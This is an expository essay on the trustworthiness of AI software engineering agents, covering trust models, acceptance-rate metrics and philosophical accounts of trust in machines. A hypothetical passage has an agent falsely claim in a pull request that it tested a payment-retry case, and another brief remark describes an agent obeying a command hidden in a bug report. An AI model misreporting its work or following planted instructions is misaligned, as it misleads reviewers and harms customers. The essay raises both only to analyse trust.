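# The trustworthiness of AI software engineers

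## What is an AI software engineer, and what does it mean to trust one?

An AI software engineer is a computer system that takes on work a human software engineer would otherwise do. It reads a description of a problem, decides on a series of steps, changes the program, tests the change and hands it over. The decisions come from a large language model, a program that produces text and code in response to text. The start-up Cognition Labs announced its product Devin as "the first AI software engineer" in March 2024, and university groups and the large AI companies released similar systems around the same time or later.

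Most systems called AI software engineers are coding agents, which are language models joined to software that lets them read files, run commands, edit code and submit changes over many steps. The name "AI software engineer" implies that the system also does the wider work of the profession. Coding agents are already common. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) credits them with hundreds of thousands of accepted changes to shared code. For most such changes, a person had to decide whether to accept the change, and research on the trustworthiness of AI software engineers examines what would justify that decision.

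### How a coding agent fixes a bug

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, but a customer is charged for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros and complains. Someone at the shop writes this up as an issue (a short report of a fault or a request) and assigns it to a coding agent.

Practitioners sum up what happens next in a formula that Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, take over: agent equals model plus harness. The harness is ordinary software around the model. It sends the model the issue and a list of tools, carries out whatever tool call the model writes, and returns the result to the model as more text. The loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the harness stops it. On the delivery bug it might run like this:

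1. The agent reads the issue and searches the code for the delivery rule. It finds a line in the checkout module that waives the charge when the total is greater than 50.
2. It writes a short plan: reproduce the fault, correct the comparison, run the tests.
3. It adds a test that puts a basket of exactly 50 euros through the checkout. The test fails, as it should, because the fault is still there.
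4. It edits the line to read "greater than or equal to 50".
5. It runs the new test and all the old ones. If one fails, the error message goes back to the model, which tries another edit.
6. It opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code base, with the altered lines and a description of what it did.
7. A human developer reviews the pull request, perhaps asks for corrections, and merges it. The change is now part of the shop's software.

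In *Agentic AI Software Engineer*, Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) describe an agent as, among other things, calling tools on its own and making up its plan as it goes. Two runs on the same issue can therefore take different routes. Designers differ on how much freedom to allow. Devin has a command line, an editor and a web browser, and uses them as a human engineer might. RepairAgent, a research system, moves through a set of states modelled on a developer's usual steps, and can use only some of its tools in each state. Agentless, another research system, has no autonomy and uses careful prompts to find the fault, repair it and check the repair. Roychoudhury and colleagues still call it an AI software engineer, which shows how loosely people use the term.

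The reviewer in the last step has a harder job than the one-character edit suggests. The shop's invoicing module may hold its own copy of the delivery rule. If it does, an agent that corrects only the checkout would pass every test, but the shop would invoice customers for delivery that the checkout had waived. Such mistakes occur. Hassan and colleagues cite one study in which agents, unlike human developers, often confined their patches to a single file, and another in which 29.6 per cent of plausible-looking fixes proved wrong on retesting or broke something else. Newer models have replaced those studied, so the percentage is a poor guide to 2026, but the reviewer still has to check for a second copy of the rule.

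### When an agent counts as an engineer

The delivery bug also raises the question of whether the 50 euros counts before or after a voucher discount, which can't be settled by reading the code. Someone has to ask what the shop meant to promise, and if the sales and accounts departments give different answers, someone has to get them to agree.

*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Ray and colleagues, 2026) starts from professional bodies' definitions of software engineering. These cover gathering requirements, design, coding, testing, deployment and years of maintenance, all within limits of cost, safety and ethics. The paper concludes that an AI agent counts as a software engineer only if it meets four conditions. It must handle a range of tasks beyond coding, show agency by planning and using tools, collaborate with people and other agents, and respect human values and constraints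 while supporting oversight.

Deployed agents clearly meet the condition on agency. Hassan and colleagues sort AI assistance into levels from 0 to 5, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars. At Level 2, a tool such as GitHub Copilot turns a description of a function into code. At Level 3, a system takes a technical goal, such as "add a caching layer", and plans and makes the changes needed to reach it. They say only that Devin, Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Jules and OpenAI's Codex "aim for" Level 3. A year later, Díaz and colleagues describe handing whole goals to agents as one of three ways of working that now coexist in industry.

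Agents write tests and documentation as well as code, and some review code. An agent could also notice the voucher question and raise it in the pull request. Getting two departments to agree on the answer would be harder, and Aleti and colleagues find it unclear how current agents could take on the social side of the work.

Agents also only partly meet the standard for collaboration. They take part in pull requests and review, but that process is under strain. Díaz and colleagues cite a report by Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers, in which AI adoption was correlated with 98 per cent more merged pull requests and 91 per cent more time spent on review. The report covers AI tools of every kind, but its findings are consistent with their complaint that the usual team methods were not designed for a member who produces work faster than anyone can read it. Hassan and colleagues propose that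 agents formally request human advice when they meet a hard trade-off, though this is part of a vision for the field and does not describe current practice. Whether an agent that did all this would be a "teammate" is disputed.

The condition on values and oversight is mostly an aspiration. The shop can write rules into the agent's instructions and withhold permission to merge, but people impose these restraints from outside. Aleti and colleagues ask for an agent that reasons about constraints itself, justifies its decisions and supports accountability. A developer who breaks the checkout has to answer to colleagues for it, whereas the agent has no professional accountability, as Díaz and colleagues put it.

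By this standard, "AI software engineer" is still the name of a goal, and Aleti and colleagues say they deliberately set the standard higher than autonomous coding. Because their definition includes respect for values, an agent that ignored every constraint would not count as an engineer at all, even an untrustworthy one. This is a little odd, because people still call a reckless human engineer an engineer, and it is useful to be able to do so.

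### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the trustor (the one who trusts), and it does not depend on the trustor's ability to monitor or control that party. Trust in this sense is an attitude that the developer reviewing the delivery fix may or may not have toward the agent.

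Trustworthiness, by contrast, consists of the properties of the agent that would justify trusting it with a given task. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, report that philosophers and psychologists agree on this distinction between trust and trustworthiness, and they keep both separate from perceived trustworthiness, which is how trustworthy the agent seems to someone. A fluent, confident description at the top of the pull request may raise perceived trustworthiness without making the patch any better.

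Reliance is behavior, such as a reviewer merging a change on the assumption that it works. She can do that without trust. If a release is due in ten minutes, she may merge a change she doubts because the alternative is no release. Baltes and colleagues point out that many developers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants and use them anyway. They therefore object to articles, some with co-authors from companies that sell such tools, that use a high rate of accepted suggestions as a proxy for trust. Developers may accept suggestions under pressure, so the acceptance rate doesn't show what they thought of the tool.

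Aleti and colleagues define trust as a human decision to rely on a system. This combines the attitude of trust with the act of relying, which Mayer and colleagues separate. The older distinction seems worth keeping, because without it we can't describe a reviewer who doesn't trust the code but approves it because a release is due. According to Baltes and colleagues, most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus some further factor, but they disagree about what that factor is.

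### The model of Mayer and colleagues, applied to the bug fix

Mayer and colleagues wrote about people in organisations, such as managers and employees. Baltes and colleagues apply the model to AI assistants, and most of it applies fairly easily to the delivery fix.

The model starts from three things that the trustor perceives in the trustee, the party to be trusted. The first is ability, which is specific to a domain. The reviewer may think the agent very good at correcting comparisons and poor at pricing policy, so whether the reviewer trusts it depends on the task. Another is integrity, the perception that the trustee keeps to principles the trustor finds acceptable. Part of the evidence for integrity is a match between words and deeds. If the agent claimed in each of its last twenty pull requests that all tests passed, and the logs show that they did, the reviewer has some reason to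 believe the same claim in the twenty-first.

Benevolence, the remaining factor, is the belief that the trustee wishes the trustor well, apart from any profit motive. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a mentor who helps a protégé without having to. Of the factors, this one fits a coding agent least well. As the closest substitute, the reviewer can check whether the agent's changes serve the purpose behind the issue or merely get the tests to pass. Mayer and colleagues also limit their definition of trust to parties that the trustor perceives as acting with volition. In their example, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Philosophers still disagree about whether an AI system is more like an employee, who can be trusted in this sense, or more like the weather.

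Trust also depends on the trustor. People differ in their propensity to trust, a fairly stable trait that matters most when they know nothing yet about the other party. Two reviewers who first encounter the agent through the same pull request can therefore start with different levels of trust without either misreading the evidence.

The trustor also weighs perceived risk, which Mayer and colleagues define as the gains and losses she sees in the situation, apart from her opinion of the particular trustee. A mistake in the checkout costs customers money, so it carries more risk than the same mistake in a tool that prints the canteen menu. In their model, the trustor takes the risk when trust exceeds perceived risk (T > R) and holds back when R > T. Mayer and colleagues give the two no common scale, so the inequality cannot predict whether a reviewer will merge a particular change. It does explain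 how one reviewer, with the same opinion of the same agent, can approve the menu fix and stop the checkout fix.

Mayer and colleagues call the act of relying on someone "risk taking in relationship." They count monitoring as a lack of such risk taking, so a reviewer who reads every line and reruns every test has taken very little risk on the agent, whatever she feels about it. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same case. When a developer reads a generated patch before accepting it, the patch's correctness and fit with the surrounding code matter most, and she will catch problems with either. If the agent commits the same patch without review, the severity of a failure becomes a main concern, because a subtle error will stay hidden until the software fails in use. The agent's consistency also matters more, because it will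 make the next such decision unsupervised.

In the model, a good outcome improves the trustor's perception of the trustee and a bad one damages it, and trust changes as a result. It matters which perception is damaged. If wrong invoices go out the next day, the reviewer will think less of the agent's ability. If the pull request also falsely claimed that the agent had checked every other use of the delivery rule, she has reason to doubt the agent's integrity too, and probably its other descriptions.

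The model covers one trustor and one trustee, but coding agents increasingly work in chains. V and colleagues describe a workflow in which one agent writes the design, a second writes code from it, and a third reviews the result. A developer who approves the final change relies on all three agents, including on design assumptions she never reread after the code was written.

### From developers' trust to the agent's trustworthiness

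Roychoudhury and colleagues brought trust to the centre of this discussion in February 2025, when they asked why industry had not widely deployed fully automated AI software engineers. They answered that the obstacle was developers' lack of trust, not resistance from management. They granted that human code has bugs too, but argued that a human author can take the blame, can usually explain the change, and has a reputation in the organisation. They wanted agents to compensate with generated tests, inferred specifications, machine-checked proofs and filters against malicious input. Their revised version, *Agentic AI Software Engineers*, kept the diagnosis when it appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in April 2026. The evidence for it is thin. Both versions cite a column about AI at work in general by the behavioural scientist Lindsay Kohler, who blames slow adoption on a lack of vision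 in the column's title, and neither version cites a survey of developers on the point. Developers can also trust an agent that does not deserve it and mistrust one that does, so more trust is not in itself an improvement. Aleti and colleagues, whose group also includes Roychoudhury's co-author Baishakhi Ray, therefore ask which properties of an agent would justify relying on it. They treat trustworthiness as a property of the agent, regardless of how its users feel.

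## Is trustworthiness a property of the agent or an attitude of the people who use it?

Aleti and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a property of the agent because developers' trust can differ from what the agent deserves. The conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't follow from that difference alone. The argument also needs the premise that trust can be mistaken. A reviewer's trust in an agent can differ from her manager's, but that doesn't show that the manager's trust is a property of the agent.

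### What trust can be mistaken about

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, develops this idea for banks, professions and public institutions. She distinguishes whom people trust from who is trustworthy. Pollsters can easily measure whom people trust. In a British poll of 2007, 90 per cent of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18 per cent said so of journalists. But people can hold such attitudes regardless of the evidence, and O'Neill gives examples of both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust. Professional investors entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while some parents refused the MMR vaccine in the false belief that it was riskier than measles. Polling would have corrected neither mistake. O'Neill mocks the kind of advertisement that claims 50,000 consumers of a biscuit can't be wrong, replying that they certainly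 can.

Combined with the remarks of Aleti and colleagues, this gives an argument in six steps:

1. Trust is an attitude of the trustor, and it can rise or fall while the agent stays exactly the same.
2. Some people trust agents that will fail them, and some mistrust agents that would have served them well.
3. These people are mistaken, and not merely out of step with their colleagues.
4. An attitude can be mistaken only if there is a fact that it ought to match and does not itself create.
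5. For trust in an agent with a given task, that fact is whether the agent would do the task properly if someone relied on it.
6. So whether an agent deserves trust with a task is a fact about the agent and the task, and nobody's trust settles it.

Some philosophical accounts of trust include the possibility of error. Carter's *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust* models trusting as a performance with an aim, so trusting can fail.

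The fourth step is the most open to challenge. A critic could accept that trust can be mistaken but argue that the standard is the attitude of better-informed people, much as one might call a joke funny if people with a good sense of humour would laugh at it. Trustworthiness would then still be an attitude, though an expert's. An example from Baltes and colleagues raises a problem for this reply. Someone reads reports of a system's excellent performance and has no reason to doubt them, so her trust is justified. But the reports are forged, and the system performs badly. Every expert could have read the same reports and been misled too. To get the right answer, the critic has to imagine experts who know how the system really performs, but then its performance is the standard and the experts' attitude adds nothing.

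Trust can also help make the party that receives it more trustworthy. A parent who leaves a teenager in charge of the house may make him more responsible. Similarly, a team that trusts a coding agent enough to let it run the full test suite may get better patches, though the added permission might also make no difference.

The political scientist Russell Hardin complained in 1996 that many writers on trust confuse it with trustworthiness. Baltes and colleagues class his own account with those based on self-interest. In it, a customer trusts a supplier when she thinks the supplier has its own reasons to look after her interests, typically because it wants to keep her business. Whether the supplier has such reasons is a fact about the supplier, and the customer may be wrong about it. This account fits a coding agent badly, since the agent has no customers to lose. It does fit the company that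 sells the agent, but the company can also keep its customers by only seeming trustworthy.

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill advises aiming for "trustworthiness before trust". Trust is the other party's response, and trying to produce it directly risks deception. A company that tries to raise developers' trust may therefore be pursuing the wrong goal, and it will have trouble noticing this if it also measures trust badly.

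### Why accepted code is a poor measure of trust

Baltes and colleagues reviewed how researchers use the word "trust". They started with 300 highly ranked search results, split evenly between software engineering, human-computer interaction and information systems. After exclusions, 13 software engineering research papers remained. One of these cited the definition by Mayer and colleagues and built on a related model, whereas all but four of the information systems papers they analysed used an established model.

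They then checked this result against the leading software engineering venues, three conferences and two journals. Of the 2,670 full papers these venues published from 2022 to 2024, 58 mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Three of the 58 defined trust, and one drew on an established model.

The search was crude. It would have missed any paper that discusses trust only in its main text, and Baltes and colleagues admit they may have missed implicit definitions. I doubt that a finer search would raise the count far above three. But the count shows only that software engineers rarely define trust, not how many of them equate it with accepting generated code. Baltes and colleagues support that criticism with a handful of other articles.

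The case against equating acceptance with trust is still strong, and deadline pressure is only part of it. A manager can order a team to accept an agent's patches but perhaps not to trust them, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people may not be able to will themselves to trust without evidence. Incentives also matter. Employers reward a developer for closing tickets, but it is often reviewers, security staff and users who deal with a patch's faults later, sometimes after she has left the company. She can therefore accept a lot of code that she doesn't trust.

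Even if acceptance measured trust, it would not measure whether the trust was deserved. Suppose Team A accepts 90 of 100 patches from an agent that gets 60 right, and Team B accepts 40 of 100 from an agent that gets 95 right. If each team accepts its correct and faulty patches at the same rate, Team A merges 36 faulty patches and Team B merges 2.

| Out of 100 patches | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
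| Correct | 60 | 95 |
| Accepted | 90 | 40 |
| Faulty but merged | 36 | 2 |
| Correct but rejected | 6 | 57 |

Ranking the two agents by acceptance puts the worse one first. The independence assumption understates the reviewers' ability, but the result doesn't depend on it. Even if Team A's reviewers were as discerning as possible, they would merge at least 30 faulty patches, because they accept 90 and only 60 are good. Team B's reviewers can merge at most 5 faulty patches, however careless they are, though they must reject at least 55 good ones. Acceptance would match correctness if both teams accepted every good patch and no faulty ones, but teams that could do that would already know which patches were good and wouldn't need acceptance as evidence.

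Acceptance data are still somewhat useful. Baltes and colleagues report an argument that these data can serve as a proxy for trust when researchers compare, say, two ways of presenting the same suggestions. They also cite a study in which a dashboard showing developers their own acceptance rates helped them adjust their expectations of the tool. In both cases the data supplement other evidence about what developers think.

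### Asking people about their trust

Researchers can instead measure trust by asking people about it. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), citing Baltes and colleagues, rejected acceptance rates as a measure of trust because acceptance is a behaviour. They asked 71 advanced computer science students to rate six statements about the coding assistant GitHub Copilot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The students rated them before and after a lecture on the tool, and again after a ten-day project in which they used it to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines.

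Shah and colleagues conclude that trust rose on average, but agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" went only from 2.96 to 3.08 and then 3.15, and neither step was statistically significant. After the lecture, students agreed much more that they knew how Copilot would behave next time (2.59 to 3.58), and somewhat more that they preferred using it. After the project, they agreed more that its output was as good as a highly competent person's. Predictability, preference and perceived ability may all be related to trust, but a student can prefer a tool because it is fast. The statement closest to the willingness to be vulnerable that Mayer and colleagues describe was about believing Copilot's output without knowing for certain that it is correct. It had the lowest final average of the six statements, at 2.55.

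Even a perfect questionnaire would measure only the students' attitudes toward Copilot. Shah and colleagues' surveys did not record how often Copilot was right, so they can't show whether the students who came to trust it more had good reason to. Baltes and colleagues add that no questionnaire captures the moment when someone depends on the tool and has something to lose if it fails.

### Trustworthy at what, and for whom?

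Team A and Team B could be using the same product. It might be right 60% of the time on a tangled billing system and 95% of the time on a small website with good tests. If so, there is no single answer to whether the agent is trustworthy, and one might suspect that the question is not about the agent at all.

The suspicion rests on confusing being relative with being subjective. Whether a key fits depends on the lock, but not on anyone's opinion of the key. Likewise, an agent's rate of correct patches on billing code is a fact about the agent and that code. The fifth step of the argument already includes a task, so the property view is consistent with this point.

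Trustworthiness can also vary with the person who relies on the agent. After the project, 36.6 per cent of the students in Shah and colleagues' study wrote that Copilot needs a competent programmer to take over where it fails. One student had added the entire program as context, but Copilot still couldn't find the file that needed changing, so the student found it by hand. A skilled programmer can therefore rely on Copilot for a task that a beginner couldn't complete with the same tool. Her skill is part of what makes the agent trustworthy for her, but her confidence isn't, because a beginner who feels sure of himself still won't find the file.

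Stakes are harder for the property view to accommodate. An agent that is right 95 times in 100 may be good enough for a program that prints a canteen menu but not for one that charges customers. The error rate is a fact, but someone has to decide how many errors are tolerable. That decision can be plainly wrong, as when a team ignores the customers its mistakes will harm. But two sensible teams may still settle on different limits, and I see no further fact that would make one of them right. Defenders of the property view should concede that, although an agent's reliability doesn't depend on what people think of it, the point at which it becomes "trustworthy enough" is partly a choice.

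### Fitting in with a team

Some of the qualities that Aleti and colleagues say make an agent trustworthy, such as teamwork and cultural sensitivity, still seem to involve people's attitudes, because whether an agent fits in with a team's culture depends partly on the team.

Suppose a team wants small pull requests, each with its tests, and an agent submits 2,000 changed lines at a time. The agent fits in badly, and this is a fact about its conduct even though the team made the rule and could drop it. Similarly, whether a car is legal to drive depends on laws that people made, but not on what the driver thinks of the car. If the team instead counted an agent as trustworthy because they felt comfortable with it, they would be judging its perceived trustworthiness, which could be high even for a careless agent if it were charming.

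Aleti and colleagues don't always distinguish trustworthiness from trust. In an earlier version of their paper, they say that trustworthiness is dynamic, then observe that developers' trust changes over time and between people, which is a point about the developers' attitude. A better example of a change in trustworthiness would be a vendor replacing the model overnight, so that the agent gets worse while every developer trusts it as much as before. Aleti and colleagues also argue that harm to society matters because it can erode trust. But an agent whose software shuts out disabled users deserves less trust because of that harm, even if nobody notices and nobody's trust falls, so a loss of trust is at most a sign of the harm. The later version of the paper improves the wording by changing "trust measurement gap" to "trustworthiness measurement gap".

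They also write of mutual trust between people and agents. The agent's side of this is easier to understand as a way of behaving than as an attitude. An agent has to treat some instructions as reliable and check others. If it obeys a command that a stranger has hidden in a bug report, it relies on the wrong party, and its users should rely on it less. Good judgement about whom to rely on is therefore part of what makes an agent trustworthy. An agent can have this judgement without feeling trust, and whether or not its users trust it.

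### The model, the agent or the organisation

If trustworthiness is a property, it could belong to several things. Aleti and colleagues speak of system, model and output levels. The same language model may produce sound patches when the harness makes it run the tests and poor ones when it doesn't. Tests and reviewers also check the patches after the agent has finished. Suppose that Team A's checks improve, so that they stop 35 of the 40 faulty patches and let all 60 good ones through. About 92 per cent of the 65 patches the team merges are now correct, although the agent is still right only 60 per cent of the time.

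A developer who has little trust in an agent's output may rely on tests and review to catch its errors, and end up treating the output as safe. Baltes and colleagues call this "trust laundering". It can be reasonable, because the tests and review may deserve the trust. It goes wrong if the team later removes these checks and lets the agent merge its own changes because "it usually works", since that record reflects the agent and the checks together.

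It matters a good deal which thing people call trustworthy, but trustworthiness remains a property rather than an attitude whichever they choose. Engineers can ask whether a car, its brakes or a whole road system is safe, and each question has its own answer. For a developer who assigns an issue, the useful unit is the model with its harness and permissions, because that combination will carry out the work. The shop's customers depend on the organisation, and most of them will never know that it uses an agent. The phrase "property of the agent" is slightly misleading if it suggests that trustworthiness depends on the model alone.

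### Does a trustworthy agent have to show it?

The philosopher Karen Jones calls one person trustworthy toward another in some area if they are competent in it and would treat the fact that the other is counting on them as a compelling reason to come through. Whether software can treat anything as a reason is disputed, and some philosophers would call an AI agent reliable at best. Jones calls someone "richly trustworthy" if they also reliably signal what others can count on them for, because people need such signals to place their trust well. This further requirement carries over to AI agents more easily.

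Team B's agent is right 95 times in 100, but the team rejects 57 good patches because it can't tell them from the bad ones. Suppose the agent marked 10 patches as doubtful and all 5 faulty ones were among them. Using the marks, the team could merge the other 90 at once and spend its time on those 10. Aleti and colleagues make a related argument in their later version, that developers need selected evidence of trustworthiness because they can't inspect everything.

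Because a signal needs an audience, trustworthiness seems to depend partly on who is judging it. Writing about human leaders in *Truth telling Transparency and Organisational Trust*, Stohr (2023) accepts that trustworthiness is partly a matter of outward performance. She also acknowledges that race, gender and perceived class affect how trustworthy a person seems, though they have nothing to do with how trustworthy the person is. She regards this as an unfortunate fact about the world, not an objection to her view. AI agents can also seem more trustworthy for irrelevant reasons, such as fluent prose or a famous vendor. Baltes and colleagues report research in which trust in a company carried over to its AI agent.

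Jones, however, requires the signal to be reliable, and its reliability doesn't depend on whether it persuades anyone. The marks on the 10 doubtful patches would be just as accurate if Team B ignored them. A good signal will often lower trust, as it should when a task is beyond the agent's ability. O'Neill points out that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, so a signal is weak evidence if it is equally easy to give when it is false. A log that the test system writes and the agent cannot edit is better evidence than the agent's statement in the pull request that all tests passed, which is easy to produce even if it is false.

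How well an agent signals its trustworthiness still depends on what its users can understand, just as its usefulness to the students depended on what they could do for themselves. O'Neill complains that many systems of accountability produce information that the people who need it can't use. These systems may improve performance without helping anyone decide whom to trust. For example, a log that only a specialist can read doesn't help a junior reviewer much.

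Despite these objections, I still think trustworthiness is a relational property and not an attitude. People's abilities, needs, agreements with each other and potential losses can all affect whether an agent is trustworthy for them. How much they trust it can affect this only indirectly, by changing what the agent does or what they let it do. Anyone who calls an agent trustworthy should therefore be able to say which model and harness they mean, for which work, with what checks, and for whom.

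## Can software be trustworthy, or only reliable?

If trustworthiness is a property, it might be nothing more than reliability, but many philosophers conclude that it involves something tools can't have. A key that opens the lock every morning is reliable, but few people would call it trustworthy in the way they would a locksmith, whom they expect not to keep a copy for himself. If these philosophers are right, a coding agent could be excellent at its work and still be unable to deserve trust.

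### Why trust seems to be more than reliance

In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by what happens when they fail. Trust, she wrote, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Someone who misses a train because her alarm clock failed may be annoyed, but the clock hasn't betrayed her. She would have a complaint against a friend who had promised to wake her and didn't bother.

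Carolyn McLeod's *Trust*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three requirements for trust. The trustor must accept being vulnerable to the other party, particularly to betrayal. She must also rely on the other party's competence, and on their willingness to do what she trusts them to do. A coding agent can be competent, and a team that uses one has something to lose, but betrayal and willingness are much harder to apply to an agent.

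Philosophers don't agree on what sort of willingness trust requires. Baier thought it was goodwill, because people feel betrayed when someone they counted on to care acts from selfishness or indifference. But people trust strangers without assuming those strangers care about them. And a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill to get her money, though he doesn't trust her.

For Katherine Hawley, to trust someone to do something is to rely on them in the belief that they have a commitment to do it and will do it. The commitment can be a promise or come with a role, and the person's motive for acting does not matter. Hawley gives the example of a partner who has come to rely on her to cook dinner every night, although he knows she never committed to it. If she stops, he goes hungry but has no grounds for feeling betrayed.

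On Hawley's account, to distrust a colleague is to believe that the colleague has a commitment and won't meet it, which explains why a colleague would resent undeserved distrust. Deciding not to rely on something isn't enough for distrust, so a team that drops a coding agent because the subscription costs too much doesn't distrust it.

McLeod reports counterexamples to Hawley's account of both trust and distrust. Andrew Kirton describes a shipwrecked sailor who trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, and who felt betrayed when they followed it. Jason D'Cruz describes a financier who profits when borrowers default. The financier believes the borrowers have a commitment to repay and doesn't rely on them to do so, yet it seems wrong to say that he distrusts them. Hawley's account is therefore probably incomplete, but it is still the most promising of these accounts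 for applying trust to software, because it doesn't require the trustee to have any particular feelings. It does require a commitment, and it is unclear whether an agent acquires one when a developer assigns it an issue, or whether only people have commitments in that situation.

### The case against trustworthy machines

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. One of the group's 52 members, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense" in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He wrote that only humans, not machines, can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He wasn't proud of the guidelines, but he still considered them the best in the world on their subject.

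Baltes and colleagues recount that Metzinger also suspected companies of using the phrase for "ethics washing". That suspicion may be justified, but people can promote a meaningful phrase for bad reasons, so the claim that it is nonsense needs a separate argument. Ryan (2020) provides one in *In AI We Trust*. He compares three accounts of trust and asks which of their requirements an AI system could meet.

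| Component of trust | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account | Can AI meet it, according to Ryan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the trustee will do the task | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Belief that the trustee is competent | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Vulnerability to the trustee | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Possibility of betrayal | Not required | Required | Required | No |
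| A particular motive | Not required | Goodwill | Commitment to the relationship | No |

Ryan starts from the premise that something can be worthy of trust only if it is possible to trust it. This seems right, as long as "trust" means the same thing in both places.

Ryan then argues that trust requires more than a prediction of how someone will behave. An employer might treat the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, but they wouldn't call him trustworthy if they knew his reasons. The rational account, which considers only whether he is likely to treat them well, implies that they can trust him. Ryan concludes that it is an account of reliance rather than trust. AI systems meet its requirements, but this shows only that people can rely on them.

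The affective account requires the trustee to care about the trustor and to be moved by the thought that the trustor is counting on them. Ryan argues that AI can't meet this requirement because it has no feelings, so nothing matters to it. Part of his support is that an AI's emotional reactions are predefined and programmed. That description doesn't fit language models, whose developers train them on examples and don't write their replies in advance. But his premise that AI has no feelings doesn't depend on that description, and an agent's ability to write better code is no evidence that it feels anything.

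On the normative account, a trustee must be able to understand what others expect and take the blame for not doing it. Ryan denies that AI can do this. Andreas Matthias had argued that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that companies already have a duty to make sure their products don't hurt people, and that a car manufacturer could not avoid responsibility for a crash by saying that the car had made its own decision.

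He concludes that all trust in AI is misplaced, though he adds that this is no reason to distrust it. The conclusion follows only if these three accounts are the only ones. Hawley's account fits none of them neatly, because it requires more than a prediction but no particular motive.

### A coding agent that breaks the payment system

Suppose an online shop's payment provider sometimes takes too long to respond, and a developer asks a coding agent to make the checkout retry the payment when this happens. The agent's patch retries without checking whether the first payment went through, and over a weekend the shop charges 400 customers twice. The agent also wrote in the pull request that it had tested this case, but the logs show that it hadn't.

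On Ryan's view, the team can be disappointed in the agent but can't properly resent it. Asking it to apologise would be pointless, even though it would produce an apology. Any real grievance is against people, such as a vendor who advertised the agent as safe for payments or a manager who let it merge its own changes.

How people feel after a failure, however, is not a very good guide to whether they trusted the machine. Ryan discusses Herman Tavani's example of a robot chauffeur that refuses to drive through a red light when Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital. Tavani would feel let down, but he admits it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because it couldn't have done anything else. Ryan counts this as disappointment, although it might seem to qualify as trust under Baier's phrase "or at least let down".

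The contrast with a human engineer is also smaller than Baier's test suggests. If the engineer had made the same mistake honestly, her colleagues probably wouldn't feel betrayed either. McLeod notes Karen Jones's point that people sometimes fail by accident, and that feeling betrayed is then the wrong reaction. Her colleagues would feel betrayed by the false statement about testing. So even between people, much of what a team wants from a patch is competence, and the rest has more to do with honesty and care. A team can check whether an agent's statements match its logs without deciding whether the agent has motives.

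Motives matter partly because they help people predict behaviour in new circumstances. An employer who treats women well only because he fears the law will probably treat them worse if the law changes. An agent that runs the tests only because its harness forces it to may skip them in another harness, but the team can check this by running it there. Careful testing under changed conditions can therefore help a team predict much of what people would predict from each other's motives. Motives also matter for other reasons, since the women would still object to the employer's reasons even if they were certain that he would never act on them. It is hard to see what the equivalent objection to a coding agent would be.

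### Obligations without motives

The philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. On their account, an artefact's obligations come from its function. A smoke alarm, for example, ought to sound when there is smoke. If it stays silent, it has failed to meet its obligation, even though nobody can sensibly blame it.

This lets defenders of trustworthy AI say that trustworthiness is more than predictability. An agent that broke the checkout every time would be predictable, but it would not be doing what it is meant to do. This also fits the fact that one bad patch doesn't settle whether an agent is trustworthy. The double charges are evidence about the agent's disposition, but the team would need to know how it handles other payment code before drawing a firm conclusion.

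Ryan could reply that "ought" means very little here, since saying that an alarm ought to sound may only mean that its makers designed it to. Simion and Kelp's view requires this weak sense of "ought" to be enough for trustworthiness, while Ryan's requires someone who can answer for the failure.

A harder problem is saying what the function is. Suppose the vendor trained its agent to produce patches that pass the available tests, while the shop uses it to keep payments correct. The retry patch passed the tests, so it may have fulfilled the vendor's purpose while failing the shop's. A program designed to steal card numbers fulfils its function every time it steals one, but its victims have no reason to call it trustworthy. Defenders of the function-based view must therefore say whose purposes count and which obligations override them.

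Philip Nickel, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes asked in 2010 whether the notion of trustworthy technology makes sense. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025), a survey of the philosophical debate, Durán and Pozzi quote their view that any notion of trustworthiness applicable to technology would have to differ significantly from trustworthiness between people. Nickel and his co-authors also rejected the rational account as a theory of trust, because it doesn't explain why people are right to feel betrayed by malice and angry at negligence.

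In Nickel's later account, from 2022, trusting an AI system involves giving it discretion. A doctor who lets a system estimate which patients will need intensive care gives it limited authority over a question she would otherwise answer herself. She expects that it will work and also that it ought to. The designers, not the system, are obliged to make sure it does. On this account, a team that lets an agent merge changes to the shop's help pages, but not its payment code, gives the agent a small amount of discretion and trusts the agent's developers through it. Durán and Pozzi object that this leaves it unclear whether the doctor trusts the system at all, or only its designers.

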